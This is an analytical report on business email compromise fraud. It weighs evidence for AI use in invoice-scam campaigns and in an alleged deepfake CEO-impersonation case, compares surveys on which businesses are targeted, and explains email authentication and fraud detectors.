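Mimecast described scam emails that each combined several tactics thirteen months before *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) presented much the same combination as new. In the campaign that Mendahun (2025) analyzed for Mimecast in *BEC Campaign Using AI Generated Fake Email Threads*, finance staff at companies around the world received an invented email thread about an unpaid bill. The thread typically began with a supplier's invoice, continued with the chief executive's confirmation, and ended with an urgent instruction to pay. Some versions also contained a reminder from the supplier and a second message from the chief executive.

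The recipient seemed to be joining a discussion that the boss had already settled, and only the final instruction was new to them. The criminals used real employees' names and adapted the threads to each company's business.

The amount depended on the supposed supplier:

| Supposed supplier | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| General professional services | about $4,850 to $10,000 |
| LinkedIn | about $12,000 to $80,000 |
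| Proforma | about $50,000 |
| ZoomInfo | about $50,000 to $90,000 |

The criminals evidently thought a well-known brand could justify a larger bill. Mendahun gives no figures for the number of emails or any losses.

Metadata in the PDF invoices shows that each came from a "headless" browser, which a program runs without opening a window. The program made each invoice moments before sending the email, and the files were all about 57 kilobytes. This is strong evidence that the criminals automated the work, but not that they used AI. An ordinary script can put a company's name into a template and save the result as a PDF, and programmers were writing such scripts before ChatGPT existed.

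The two campaigns are similar enough that the same group, or two groups using the same template, could have run them, but neither company makes that connection.

### How strong the signs of AI are

Both companies found their best evidence of AI in the emails' code. Formatted emails are written in HTML, the language of web pages, which can contain comments, or notes that the recipient never sees. In the Mimecast campaign, comments labeled the parts of the invented thread, for example as the chief executive's confirmation or the final notice to accounting. Microsoft found long comments that explained sections and style settings. Chatbots often add such comments to the code they write, and a criminal who pastes it into an email may leave them in.

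Neither company publishes error rates for its signs, so the last column is a rough judgment.

| Sign | Reported by | Explanation without AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory comments in the code | Both | Human developers label sections too | Moderate |
| Neatly labeled, highly uniform structure | Microsoft | All emails from one template look alike | Weak |
| Rows of equals signs as dividers | Microsoft | Programmers have long used them | Weak |
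| Em dashes (long dashes) | Microsoft | Many people use them, and word processors insert them | Very weak |
| Fluent, coherent text without mistakes | Mimecast | A competent person wrote it | Weak |

The FBI was already describing well-worded payment requests in January 2015, so Mendahun goes too far in calling the fluent text "strongly indicative" of a language model.

The comments are better evidence, but their value depends on how often people write similar ones. Suppose that AI built one in five fraudulent email templates, and that 60 percent of AI-built templates contain detailed comments. If 10 percent of human-built templates also contain them, a template with such comments has a 60 percent chance of being AI-built. If 30 percent of human-built templates do, the chance falls to 33 percent. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates. Several weak signs together can make a stronger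 case, but not if they share a cause, and a tidy human developer might well produce the comments, the section labels and the rows of equals signs.

Even if a chatbot built the template, a person could have written the words in it. Microsoft acknowledges that the signs of AI use it found do not establish how much of the content AI generated. It also lists "ACH Parment" among the suspicious phrases in subject lines. If that misspelling comes from the criminals and not from Microsoft's blog post, a person probably typed it, since language models rarely make such mistakes unless asked to.

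Microsoft introduces the campaign with the general claim that AI has allowed criminals to tailor emails to their recipients. The tailoring it describes in this case is modest, since the company and executive names changed between targets but the story and invoice identifiers stayed largely the same. Mail merge, a decades-old office function that fills in names from a list, can do that. AI could have helped with the harder work of finding a million addresses and matching them to the right executives, but Microsoft gives no evidence that it did.

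The uniform template is also evidence against style imitation. If the criminals sent every company the same few lines of approval, they can't have copied how each chief executive writes. The Mimecast threads were better adapted to their targets, but the details Mendahun mentions, employee names and business context, are matters of content rather than writing style.

Evidence from the criminals' side, such as saved prompts on a seized computer or account records from an AI company, would be much more convincing than anything in an email. Neither Microsoft nor Mimecast reports having such evidence.

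### Cloned voices and faces

An invented thread appears to show other people confirming the request, all within a single email. A phone or video call is more persuasive because the employee seems to get confirmation through a separate channel.

Voice cloning software learns a person's voice from recordings and then produces new speech in it. An older AI Business article, *UAE Authorities Request US Help in Tracking Down 'Deep Voice' Scammers*, quotes a security consultant's estimate that an accurate copy takes two to three hours of recordings. Current tools need far less, often under a minute, and many executives have spoken for longer than that in interviews or online talks.

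A criminal can use a cloned voice in two ways. With text-to-speech, they type the words and the software reads them aloud, which works for a voicemail but can cause awkward pauses in a conversation. With voice conversion, they speak normally and the software changes their voice into the cloned one after a short delay. Live video impersonation similarly uses software to track the criminal's face through a camera and draw an executive's face over it in each frame. Poor picture quality can hide the flaws, and most people are used to bad video calls.

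Neither technique gives the criminal the executive's knowledge. Someone using voice conversion still has to answer questions, explain an unusual request and react when the employee hesitates, so the conversation can go wrong even if the copy of the voice is excellent.

Criminals were using AI impersonation before the current AI boom. In 2019 they used a cloned voice to defraud a UK energy company of $240,000. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering company Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with a fake finance chief and other fake colleagues. The employee had reportedly been suspicious of the first email until that call.

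The Arup case shows why the second channel is useful to a criminal. A careful employee who doubts an email may look for confirmation elsewhere, and a familiar face on a call seems to provide it. The criminals had arranged both the email and the call, so the call added no independent evidence. A call-back check would avoid this problem.

### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Police had arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom between June and September, and the United States was seeking their extradition, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI of any kind, so the title does not imply an unusually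 powerful system. McClallen (2026), in *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence*, repeats the term without explaining it.

The three men are charged with wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and related conspiracies. No court has yet tested the charges, and the men are presumed innocent. The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026).

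The group allegedly targeted a large New York investment firm in October 2024. An employee received a message that seemed to come from the chief executive: "We need to bring you into a deal we're working on." The employee would have to sign a nondisclosure agreement and contact a lawyer at a prominent law firm. The employee then authorized a transfer of $2.85 million, which the firm's operations department stopped at the last moment. In *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, Edelson (2026) takes this account from the indictment and adds that the group sometimes sent messages through electronic signature services such as DocuSign before arranging a call.

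The targets often worked in accounting. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an email from the supposed chief executive followed by a phone or video call. Prosecutors allege that the group used AI on these calls to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes image. The fake executive then referred the employee to a fake lawyer, who gave wire transfer instructions.

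The voice made the email more believable to the employee, as did the lawyer, who seemed to be an outsider with knowledge of the same deal. The demand for secrecy kept the employee from asking anyone who could have exposed the fraud. Soall, who allegedly played most of the British lawyers, had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call" that was meant to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*.

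Prosecutors list six thefts:

| Alleged victim | Amount |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The public accounts do not itemize the other $97 million.

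#### The part AI allegedly played

The AI allegations mainly concern voices and, in some cases, faces. The published accounts contain no allegation that a language model wrote the emails, and the one script they mention was handwritten. The case is therefore not evidence for the press claim that AI copies executives' writing.

It is less clear how much AI the group needed to impersonate lawyers. Prosecutors allege that it imitated the voices or images of both executives and lawyers, and Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that AI made the impostors look and sound like real lawyers. But an accounts employee has probably never heard a partner at a London law firm speak, so a confident person with a suitable accent and a script might be just as convincing without AI. The group could also have used such a person and AI on the same call, because voice conversion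 still requires somebody to speak.

Prosecutors have published little evidence for the AI allegations. Their release does not name the software, explain how the imitation worked or mention any recovery of money, as Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out. Prosecutors may have recordings or seized devices that they have not disclosed.

A trial might not settle the question either. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money by deception using electronic communications, and aggravated identity theft involves unlawfully using another person's identity. Neither crime requires AI, so a jury could convict without deciding whether the chief executive's voice came from software or a human impersonator.

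If the allegations are right, the case suggests that the FBI's count of AI-related BEC is too low. If the thefts were spread evenly over the 20 months, about $77 million was stolen in 2025, well over twice the $30 million that IC3 recorded for the whole year, though the thefts may have been concentrated in 2024. Some victims were outside the United States and may not have complained to IC3. Others may not have mentioned AI or may have realized only later that the group had used it.

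#### The laundering

Greig reports that the money went to accounts in the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China, and then into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors say that Hazan, who allegedly handled much of the laundering, boasted of laundering more than $400 million in the previous three years. He may have exaggerated, but if the figure is even roughly accurate, most of that money came from outside this scheme, and a group that can hire such a launderer is less likely than most to run short of bank accounts.

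### Moderate sums from many companies, millions from a few

The New York group also targeted thousands of companies, according to the Associated Press report, so it differs from the mass mailers mainly in what happened after the first contact.

| | Mimecast campaign | Microsoft campaign | New York case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Not published | More than 1 million emails | Thousands of companies |
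| Amount per payment | $4,850 to $90,000 requested | Nearly $50,000 requested | $2.7 million to $11.6 million in the listed thefts |
| False confirmation | Invented thread | Invented thread | Calls with an "executive" and a "lawyer" |
| Total loss | Not published | Not published | More than $129 million alleged |
| Basis for the AI claim | Code comments, fluent text | Code comments, uniform structure, punctuation | Prosecutors' allegations |

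The six listed thefts average about $5.3 million. If that were typical, around 24 thefts would account for the full $129 million. The true number may be higher, because prosecutors may have picked the largest cases to list. The senders of the ServiceNow emails would need about 2,600 payments of $50,000 to steal as much, or one for every 390 emails.

Sending the emails costs so little that even a very low success rate might be worthwhile for the criminals. At an assumed rate of one payment per 100,000 emails, a million emails would bring in ten payments and about $500,000 before laundering costs. Microsoft saw accounts at several banks in the invoices, which would let the criminals keep collecting if one bank froze an account.

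AI would help the two kinds of fraud differently. In the earlier profit formula, using a chatbot to write a template lowers the cost per target. This saving may be small for a mass mailing, because criminals can spread the cost of one template over a million recipients. A cloned voice raises the chance that an employee who has already replied will pay, and with millions of dollars at stake, even a small increase is worth a lot.

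Calls also take much more labor, because one person has to play the executive and another the lawyer, and both may have to keep it up for days. The group could email thousands of companies but hold long conversations with only some of them, so it had good reason to ask for large sums. AI systems that can talk on the phone by themselves might remove that limit, but the New York allegations describe a man reading from a handwritten script.

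These cases can't show which kind of fraud is more common. An email provider can see a million similar messages within hours, even if nobody pays. Phone fraud is usually discovered only when a victim reports it. The New York charges became public more than two years after the alleged scheme began.

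## Whether small businesses are the main targets

Small businesses probably make up most of the businesses that lose money to BEC, because most businesses are small. But the most detailed survey by company size suggests that fraud affects a larger share of big organizations, which have also suffered the largest known thefts. The best reason to single out small businesses is that a loss a large company would hardly notice can leave a small one without money for wages.

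### What "main target" could mean

The press claim of May 2026 that small businesses are the main targets could mean at least four things:

- Most of the victims are small businesses.
- Criminals attack or rob a larger share of small businesses than of large ones.
- Small businesses lose more money in total.
- Small businesses suffer more from a loss, relative to their size.

Small businesses can make up most of the victims even if a small business is less likely to fall victim than a large one. Suppose that 98 of every 100 businesses are small, and that a large business is ten times as likely to fall victim. Small businesses would still account for 83 percent of the victims.

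The FBI's figures cannot test any of the four, because its BEC total combines companies of all sizes with private individuals. IC3 (2024) says targets range from small local businesses to larger corporations and include personal transactions, but it does not rank them.

### The AFP survey

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for people who manage organizations' money, breaks down its survey results by organization size. In January 2026 it asked treasurers, cash managers and people in similar jobs about payments fraud in 2025, and 465 replied (AFP, 2026). Payments fraud includes forged checks and stolen cards as well as BEC. The figures in the table's "all organizations" rows are AFP's percentages multiplied together.

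| | Revenue under $1 billion | Revenue of at least $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced attempted or actual payments fraud | 67% | 81% |
| Of those, reported BEC or other fraudulent email | 72% | 75% |
| BEC or fraudulent email, as a share of all organizations | 48% | 61% |
| Of those with payments fraud, lost money | 48% | 66% |
| Lost money, as a share of all organizations | 32% | 53% |
| Of those that lost money, recovered nothing | 24% | 19% |
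| Of those that lost money, recovered less than 10%, including nothing | 48% | 31% |

Larger organizations fare worse on every measure except recovery. U.S. Bank's *Fight the battle against payments fraud* describes them as "slightly more susceptible" to BEC, which fits the gap between 72 and 75 percent. But those percentages cover only organizations that experienced payments fraud, which excludes a larger share of the smaller ones. Among all organizations, the gap is 13 percentage points.

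The survey's best-known result has the same problem. Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026) repeats AFP's finding that 74 percent of organizations experienced BEC in 2025, up from 63 percent in 2024. Only 76 percent experienced payments fraud of any kind, so if 74 percent of all organizations had met BEC, nearly every organization with payments fraud would have met it. AFP's own breakdown by size puts that share at 72 to 75 percent. The 74 percent is therefore almost certainly a share of the organizations that experienced fraud, which would make it about 56 percent of all respondents. (One of AFP's tables gives an overall figure of 70 percent. That is below the figures for both size groups, so it looks like a mistake.)

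These figures also count attempts, so a treasurer who receives a clumsy fake invoice and deletes it counts in the survey as having experienced BEC.

A higher rate among large organizations does not prove that criminals prefer them. Suppose each person who handles payments has a 5 percent chance of receiving a fraudulent request in a given year. A company with one such person has the same chance of an attempt, while a company with 30 has a 79 percent chance of at least one. Large companies may also be better at noticing attempts, because they have staff whose job is to look for them.

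#### How small the "smaller" organizations are

AFP separates smaller organizations from larger ones at $1 billion in annual revenue, so a company with $900 million counts as smaller. Only 7 percent of the respondents, or about 33 people, worked for organizations with revenue under $50 million. AFP sent the questionnaire to its members and prospective members with titles such as treasurer or director of treasury, and a company with 20 employees rarely has anyone in such a role. The survey provides decent evidence about medium-sized and large organizations but very little about the businesses that most people would call small.

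#### Who recovers the money

AFP's *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) states that smaller firms face fraud less often but are "much more likely to absorb the full financial loss" when it succeeds. The difference between 24 and 19 percent is too small to support that claim. It is based on roughly 60 smaller and 150 larger organizations that lost money, so it could easily be chance.

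Including organizations that recovered only a little makes the difference clearer. Nearly half of the smaller organizations recovered less than a tenth of their money, compared with just under a third of the larger ones. AFP attributes this to the larger organizations' stronger systems for detecting and reporting fraud. That seems plausible, though the figures cover every kind of payments fraud, and the two groups may have lost money in different ways.

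Larger organizations lose money to fraud more often, so losing money and recovering none of it is at least as common among them as among smaller ones. Based on AFP's percentages, this happened to about 10 percent of all larger organizations in 2025, compared with about 8 percent of all smaller ones.

### The Columbia Bank survey

An annual survey of businesses by Columbia Bank, a US bank, produced a much higher figure. According to Straight Arrow's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?*, the June 2026 survey found that roughly 70 percent of small and midsized businesses had lost money to fraud in the past year. Kathryn Albright, who runs the bank's payments and deposits business, said the figure had been 35 or 40 percent in past years and attributed the rise partly to AI.

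Retail Banker International reports that the survey covered nearly 1,200 businesses, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for such a big rise. Columbia Bank (2026) describes the businesses as "small and middle market", and a middle-market company can have hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The bank did not survey large companies, so even if the 70 percent figure is right, it doesn't show that small businesses fare worse than larger ones.

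The 70 percent is also hard to reconcile with AFP's results, in which about 32 percent of organizations with revenue under $1 billion lost money to payments fraud in 2025. The bank asked about fraud-related losses in general, which could include losses that AFP leaves out, such as theft by employees. The businesses in the bank's survey may also be smaller than those in AFP's, and the two surveys cover slightly different periods.

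It is less clear why the bank's figure nearly doubled. AFP's figure for attempted or actual payments fraud fell slightly in 2025, and the FBI's count of BEC complaints rose 16 percent. If fraud against small and midsized businesses had really doubled within a year or so, other counts would probably show some sign of it. A change in the question or in the mix of businesses could explain part of the jump. Albright's view that AI contributed is an interpretation, because a count of losses does not indicate how the criminals worked.

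Straight Arrow also quotes Jon Stockton, the bank's fraud director, as saying AI can replicate the grammar and tone that "the victim typically speaks in". That means imitating the recipient's style, whereas the press claim about executives, vendors and accountants is about imitating the supposed sender's. The article gives no example of a criminal imitating either style.

### Canadian figures

The Canadian Press' *Fewer break-ins, more con jobs* (2026) reports that AI-driven fraud is leaving small businesses particularly vulnerable. It gives several statistics, none of which compares small businesses with large ones:

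| Source | Who the figure covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Federation of Independent Business, 2024 | Smaller businesses | Half had been a target or victim of fraud in the previous year |
| TransUnion, June 2026 | Leaders of large companies | 42% reported an increase in scams over the past year |
| Statistics Canada, October 2026 | Businesses that had a cybersecurity incident in 2025 | 55% of them experienced scams and fraud |

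The first two surveys measured different things. TransUnion's 42 percent excludes large companies that received only as many scams as the year before, while the federation's 50 percent includes small businesses that received just one.

The Statistics Canada figure was 50 percent in 2023 and 44 percent in 2021, while the share reporting ransomware fell from 13 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2025. Ali Dehghantanha, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Guelph, sees this as a shift from break-ins to "con jobs". The figures support a shift in the mix of incidents, but they do not show that more businesses had a scam, because they cover only businesses that had an incident. For example, if the share of businesses with any incident had fallen from 20 to 18 percent between 2023 and 2025, the share of all businesses with a scam would have stayed at about 10 percent.

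The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre put reported losses from spear phishing at C$57.7 million in the first half of 2026, compared with just over C$68 million in all of 2025. Its definition of spear phishing includes posing as a supplier to redirect payments. At that pace, losses for 2026 would be about 70 percent higher than in 2025. The Canadian Press gives no breakdown by company size, and a few very large thefts could account for much of the increase.

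The centre estimates that only 5 to 10 percent of fraud is reported to anyone, so even a count of complaints by company size could mislead. If large companies were twice as likely as small ones to report a theft, the ratio of large to small companies among complaints would be double the ratio among actual thefts.

### Who loses the most money

Larger organizations may well lose most of the money even if most victims are small. For example, the FBI's 2025 average of $123,000 per BEC complaint would fit 1,000 complaints in which 900 small businesses lost $30,000 each and 100 larger ones lost $960,000 each. The small businesses would then be 90 percent of the victims and account for 22 percent of the losses. Other mixes would produce the same average, so this is only a possibility.

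The known cases also suggest that small businesses are not the main targets, though large thefts are more likely to make the news. In the New York indictment, the smallest of the six listed thefts was about $2.7 million, or 56 times the $48,000 in the Dunmore example. Few small businesses could make a payment of that size.

### An eight-person company in Ontario

Abtron Electric and Automation, an electrical contractor in Stratford, Ontario, lost $36,070 (Canadian) in 2026. Owner Jeff Diebolt's wife, who is also his business partner, corresponded with suppliers about payments. Criminals used an email address with one extra letter to enter an existing conversation between her and a longtime supplier, and asked her to send future payments to a different Canadian bank account.

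She wrote to them for nearly two months and made five payments averaging about $7,200. In *This Ontario small business lost $36,000 in an email scam* (Foran, 2026), Diebolt says that the signature, the logo and everything else looked the same as usual. According to Foran, the fraud came to light when the real supplier asked why it wasn't getting paid. The Canadian Press reports that an email bounced back, and both may have happened.

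Neither account explains how the criminals got into the conversation. They apparently knew what the two companies were discussing, so they had probably gained access to a mailbox at one of them. There is no evidence that they used AI, although The Canadian Press presents the case as part of a wave of AI-driven crime.

The company has recovered none of the money. Diebolt told Foran it was for "people's wages and Christmas bonuses", which he intended to pay first. The loss comes to about $4,500 for each of the company's eight employees. A company with 1,000 employees would have to lose about $4.5 million to lose as much per employee.

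Losses can also be measured as a share of profit. If Dunmore Builders has revenue of $4 million a year and keeps 5 percent of it, or $200,000, as profit, the $48,000 it sent to the criminals is 24 percent of that profit. Dunmore would need $960,000 of additional work at the same margin to earn it back. A company with revenue of $1 billion and the same margin would have to lose $12 million, slightly more than the largest theft listed in the New York indictment, to lose the same share of its profit.

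A cash shortage can be a more urgent problem than lost profit. Dunmore still owes Kellet for the timbers and may have to pay the $48,000 again before its own customers pay it. Charles Finlay, who heads a cybersecurity center at Toronto Metropolitan University, told The Canadian Press that a "significant percentage" of small and medium-sized businesses do not survive a serious cyberattack. He gave no number, and a serious cyberattack could also mean ransomware that halts work for weeks, so it is unclear how often BEC alone closes a business.

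### What makes each size attractive

In many small companies, one person receives the invoice, changes the bank details and makes the payment, so a criminal has to deceive only that person. That person often has several other duties. Business Victoria's *How to protect your small business from AI scams*, an Australian state government guide, describes owners and staff who work under pressure and may quickly approve an invoice or respond to a supplier's urgent request.

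Small companies also have less help with security. Diebolt thought the company was well protected because it used Microsoft's email service and he had hired an outside firm to manage its IT. This setup can keep computers running and block much malicious email without making anyone responsible for questioning a change of bank account.

The boss of a small company is also more likely to write directly to an employee by email or text, as Claire Rosenzweig of the Better Business Bureau in New York told Newsday. A message from the chief executive would seem odd to a junior accounts clerk at a company with 10,000 employees, but it could be routine at a company with ten. But the clerk at the small company may sit near the boss and know how the boss writes. At Abtron, the owner's spouse handled the payments, so a fake email from the owner would have been unlikely to work. Small companies are probably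 more exposed to impersonation of their vendors than of the boss, because vendors work elsewhere and may communicate mostly by email.

Large organizations offer bigger payments. Jean Leroux, an analyst at the social media research company Graphika, told Straight Arrow that a scammer who compromises a finance chief can expect a much bigger payout. An organization's size can also help the scammer, because an accounts department that handles thousands of suppliers will not know most of them personally, and an employee may never have spoken to the executive who supposedly needs a secret transfer.

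AFP's results partly support the idea that complicated payment operations create openings for fraud. Among organizations that had at least $1 billion in revenue and experienced fraud, 40 percent of those with more than 100 payment accounts reported invoice fraud, compared with 20 percent of those with fewer than 26. Attempts using deepfakes (fake audio or video made with AI) were also more common (13 percent compared with 6 percent). But the organizations with more than 100 accounts were less likely to experience payments fraud at all (74 percent compared with 83 percent), and fewer than 100 of them answered the survey.

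Criminals therefore have reasons to pursue both small and large businesses. Dehghantanha told The Canadian Press that AI "made small businesses worth robbing" when they had previously been too much trouble for the money. Lowering the cost of tailoring messages could have that effect, as the earlier calculation with invented numbers showed. To test his claim, researchers would need to know whether small companies' share of completed frauds has risen since criminals started using AI, and none of these surveys measures that.

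### Homebuyers, public bodies and nonprofits

Many BEC victims are not businesses. According to FOX6's *Wisconsin BBB*, the Better Business Bureau says the usual target is someone who pays bills in a business, government or nonprofit organization. A Fortune article (2022), written before ChatGPT existed, included a San Francisco nonprofit among the victims.

Small public bodies can make very large payments. Surfside Beach sent criminals about $127 for each of its 4,300 residents. A private company with so few people behind it would seldom pay a single bill that large, but a town has to when it buries its power lines.

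Homebuyers may suffer the most relative to their means. The average loss in the 2022 property cases, about $195,000, can be many years of a family's savings. A homebuyer has no accounts department to check the payment instructions and may never have wired a large sum before.

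## How fraudulent emails are detected, and what is missed

Before anyone reads them, most emails are checked automatically by the recipient's mail system, which verifies where the message came from, then looks for signs of fraud in its content and in the sender's past behavior. These checks can stop emails with forged addresses and a great deal of mass phishing, but they are much less effective against a plain payment request from a lookalike domain or a hijacked mailbox.

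### How mail servers check the sender

Every email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address for delivery, while the recipient normally sees only the address in the "From" line. Kitterman (2014) explains in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)* that email's basic rules let a sender put any domain in the envelope address. The visible address is just as easy to forge.

Three optional standards make forgery harder. Suppose that Kellet Lumber, the supplier in the earlier invented example, uses all of them, and that an email from Kellet arrives at Dunmore Builders:

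1. Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the sending server. Kellet publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Dunmore's mail server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks that the sending server is on it.
2. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks a signature. Kellet's server adds a digital signature to each outgoing message. If the signature is valid, Dunmore's server knows which domain signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts.
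3. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) ties these results to the address the bookkeeper sees. The message passes if the visible domain matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. If it fails, Dunmore's server looks up Kellet's published policy, which asks it to do nothing, treat the message as suspicious or reject it.

SPF and DKIM are not enough on their own because a criminal can pass both using their own domain. The criminal sends the email from their own server, uses their own domain in the envelope and the signature, and puts Kellet's address only in the "From" line. DMARC detects the mismatch between the domain in the "From" line and the domain that passed SPF and DKIM.

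| What the criminal does | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges Kellet's exact address | Can pass, for the criminal's domain | Can pass, for the criminal's domain | Fails |
| Uses "Kellet Lumber" as the display name on an unrelated account | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Writes from a lookalike domain with all three standards set up | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Writes from Kellet's hijacked mailbox | Passes | Passes | Passes |

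The last three kinds of message pass because they do come from the domain in their address. The current DMARC standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), states that it does not address similar-looking domains or misleading display names. DMARC also does not check who is using a mailbox. When the criminal wrote from the account of Kellet's clerk, Kellet's own server would have signed the email containing the false bank details.

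Most phishing emails don't seem to forge the sender's address. Liu and colleagues found that only 10 percent of the emails in a public collection of real phishing did so. Authentication may be partly responsible, by pushing criminals toward other methods.

Mail programs could expose some lookalike domains by showing every domain in lowercase. The criminal in the Surfside Beach case replaced the l in "wildcat" with a capital I. Domain names ignore capitalization, so the registered name was really "wiidcat", and displaying it in lowercase would have made the trick visible.

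#### Policies that block nothing

Dunmore cannot turn on this protection for Kellet's address, because only a domain's owner can publish its records. Many owners have not published them. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 56.5 percent of 12 million domains. In July 2026, Berezin found DMARC records on 458,467 domains in a list of the million most popular (*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, 2026). Only 46.9 percent of those records specified that receivers should quarantine or reject all failing messages, so roughly a fifth of the million domains had an enforced policy.

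Large email providers may have encouraged domain owners to publish DMARC records that do nothing. Google and Yahoo announced in 2023 that anyone sending them 5,000 or more emails a day would need a DMARC record, and Microsoft followed in 2025. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) says that a policy requesting no action meets the requirement. The most common record in Berezin's data, which appears on 58,064 domains, requests neither action nor reports.

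Domain owners have reason to start cautiously, because a mistake in the SPF or DKIM settings can make a company's real invoices fail the check, and a strict policy would then block them. Länge and colleagues recommend collecting reports first, fixing any problems and then rejecting emails that fail.

### What filters look for

After a message passes authentication, a filter checks for other warning signs, such as a link to a known phishing site, a dangerous attachment, odd formatting or a server with a bad reputation. A two-line request to use a new bank account may have none of these. Its wording is also hard to distinguish from a real supplier's request, because suppliers sometimes change banks and ask customers to update their records.

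Liu and colleagues tested two widely used email filters with default settings. SpamAssassin caught 8 percent of 794 recent phishing emails and RSpamd caught 47 percent. Each caught fewer than 1 in 300 of the 14,672 targeted emails that the researchers had generated with AI. The filters might work better with a company's own settings, and they had no real delivery history to check because the AI-generated emails had never been sent. But their most active rules concerned transport and formatting, which a careful criminal can get right.

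The sender's history can reveal fraud that the text of an email does not. If a supplier has written from one domain for five years, a first message from another domain is suspicious however good its English is. Some commercial systems already record who normally writes to whom. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (Dube, 2025) proposes also recording each person's usual hours and email program.

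Emails from a hijacked mailbox come from a familiar address, so Dube tested whether software could recognize the sender's writing instead. He took 369 emails by each of two Enron employees and trained a small neural network for each employee to separate their emails from 1,017 others. These included emails by other Enron staff, examples of BEC, and the first employee's emails rewritten by GPT-4. In the final tests, each network caught all 205 false emails but wrongly flagged some genuine ones: 3 of 73 for one employee and 4 of 73 for the other, or about 4 and 5 percent. At those rates, someone who sends 30 emails a day would trigger one or two false alarms a day on average.

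The false emails were also easier to spot than deliberate imitations of the employee would be, because Dube asked GPT-4 to write in the tone of the *New York Times* and left deliberate imitation to future work. The words that most helped a simpler detector in the same study included "Thanks", "FYI", "Dear" and "Sincerely", which a criminal who has read someone's mailbox can copy.

Writing profiles would be most useful inside a company, where the system can learn from everything an employee sends. But according to Dube, many organizations do not run internal emails through their security systems because of the cost or added complexity. A false instruction from an executive's hijacked account could then reach an accounts clerk unfiltered. A supplier's staff are harder to profile because there are fewer samples of their writing. Dunmore, for example, may have only a few dozen emails from Kellet's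 clerk.

### Detectors built for BEC

Adjei and Ayivor (2025), in *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency*, compared two ways to detect BEC from an email's text. One used DistilBERT, a compact language model they trained to classify whole emails as honest or fraudulent. The other used CatBoost, which worked from 35 measured features, such as urgency, appeals to authority, punctuation and the number of links. They also tried a much simpler method based on weighted word counts.

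The dataset contained 4,003 genuine emails derived from the Enron collection and 3,987 AI-written fraudulent emails covering 30 types of business email compromise. The researchers set aside 1,586 of these emails for testing.

| Detector | Frauds caught | Alerts that were correct | Time per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 100% | 99.6% | 7.4 milliseconds, on a graphics processor |
| 35 features | 93.8% | 93.9% | 0.9 milliseconds |
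| Word counts | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.07 milliseconds |

The language model clearly beat the feature-based detector, but so did a method that counted words, which suggests that the test was easy. The genuine emails came from one energy company, Enron, in 2001 and 2002, and the frauds came from a chatbot more than twenty years later. A detector could score well by recognizing Enron's vocabulary or the chatbot's style, without learning anything about fraud. Adjei and Ayivor acknowledge that using old genuine emails and artificial frauds limits their results.

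Altering the characters in an email also made the feature-based detector miss more frauds. In 30 percent of the frauds, the researchers had inserted invisible characters or replaced letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets. The detector caught 93 percent of these when it first converted the text back to normal, but only 51 percent when it did not.

At a more sensitive setting, the feature-based detector missed only one fraudulent email but flagged 37 of 801 genuine ones. The missed email had the subject "Pmnt for Johns-Deleon" and the body "Sent from my phone," which left hardly any language to analyze. Adjei and Ayivor suggest having a person review any email of fewer than 15 words that contains a financial keyword. Their sample keywords include "payment" and "invoice" but not "pmnt", so a filter using only the sample keywords would still miss this email.

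#### Checking the claimed identity

PiMRef, Liu and colleagues' detector, checks the sender's claimed identity and mostly ignores style. It finds that identity in the name, subject or text, then looks up the organization's official email domains and compares them with the sender's. If they differ and the message also asks the recipient to do something, PiMRef raises an alert. If the sender claims to be a colleague, it checks that the sender and recipient share a domain.

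This approach still works well when fraudulent emails are better written, because the wording doesn't change the domain an email comes from. The table compares it with three other detectors. The first two were trained on old collections of phishing and genuine email, and the third uses GPT-4 to classify emails.

| Detector | False alarms on 2,103 genuine emails | Caught, of 794 recent phishing emails | Caught, of 14,672 AI-written targeted emails |
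|---|---|---|---|
| D-Fence | 97.1% | 99.2% | 0% |
| HelpHed (one version) | 14.6% | 86.3% | 96.3% |
| ChatSpamDetector | 9.9% | 100% | 76.0% |
| PiMRef | 1.2% | 93.1% | 86.4% |

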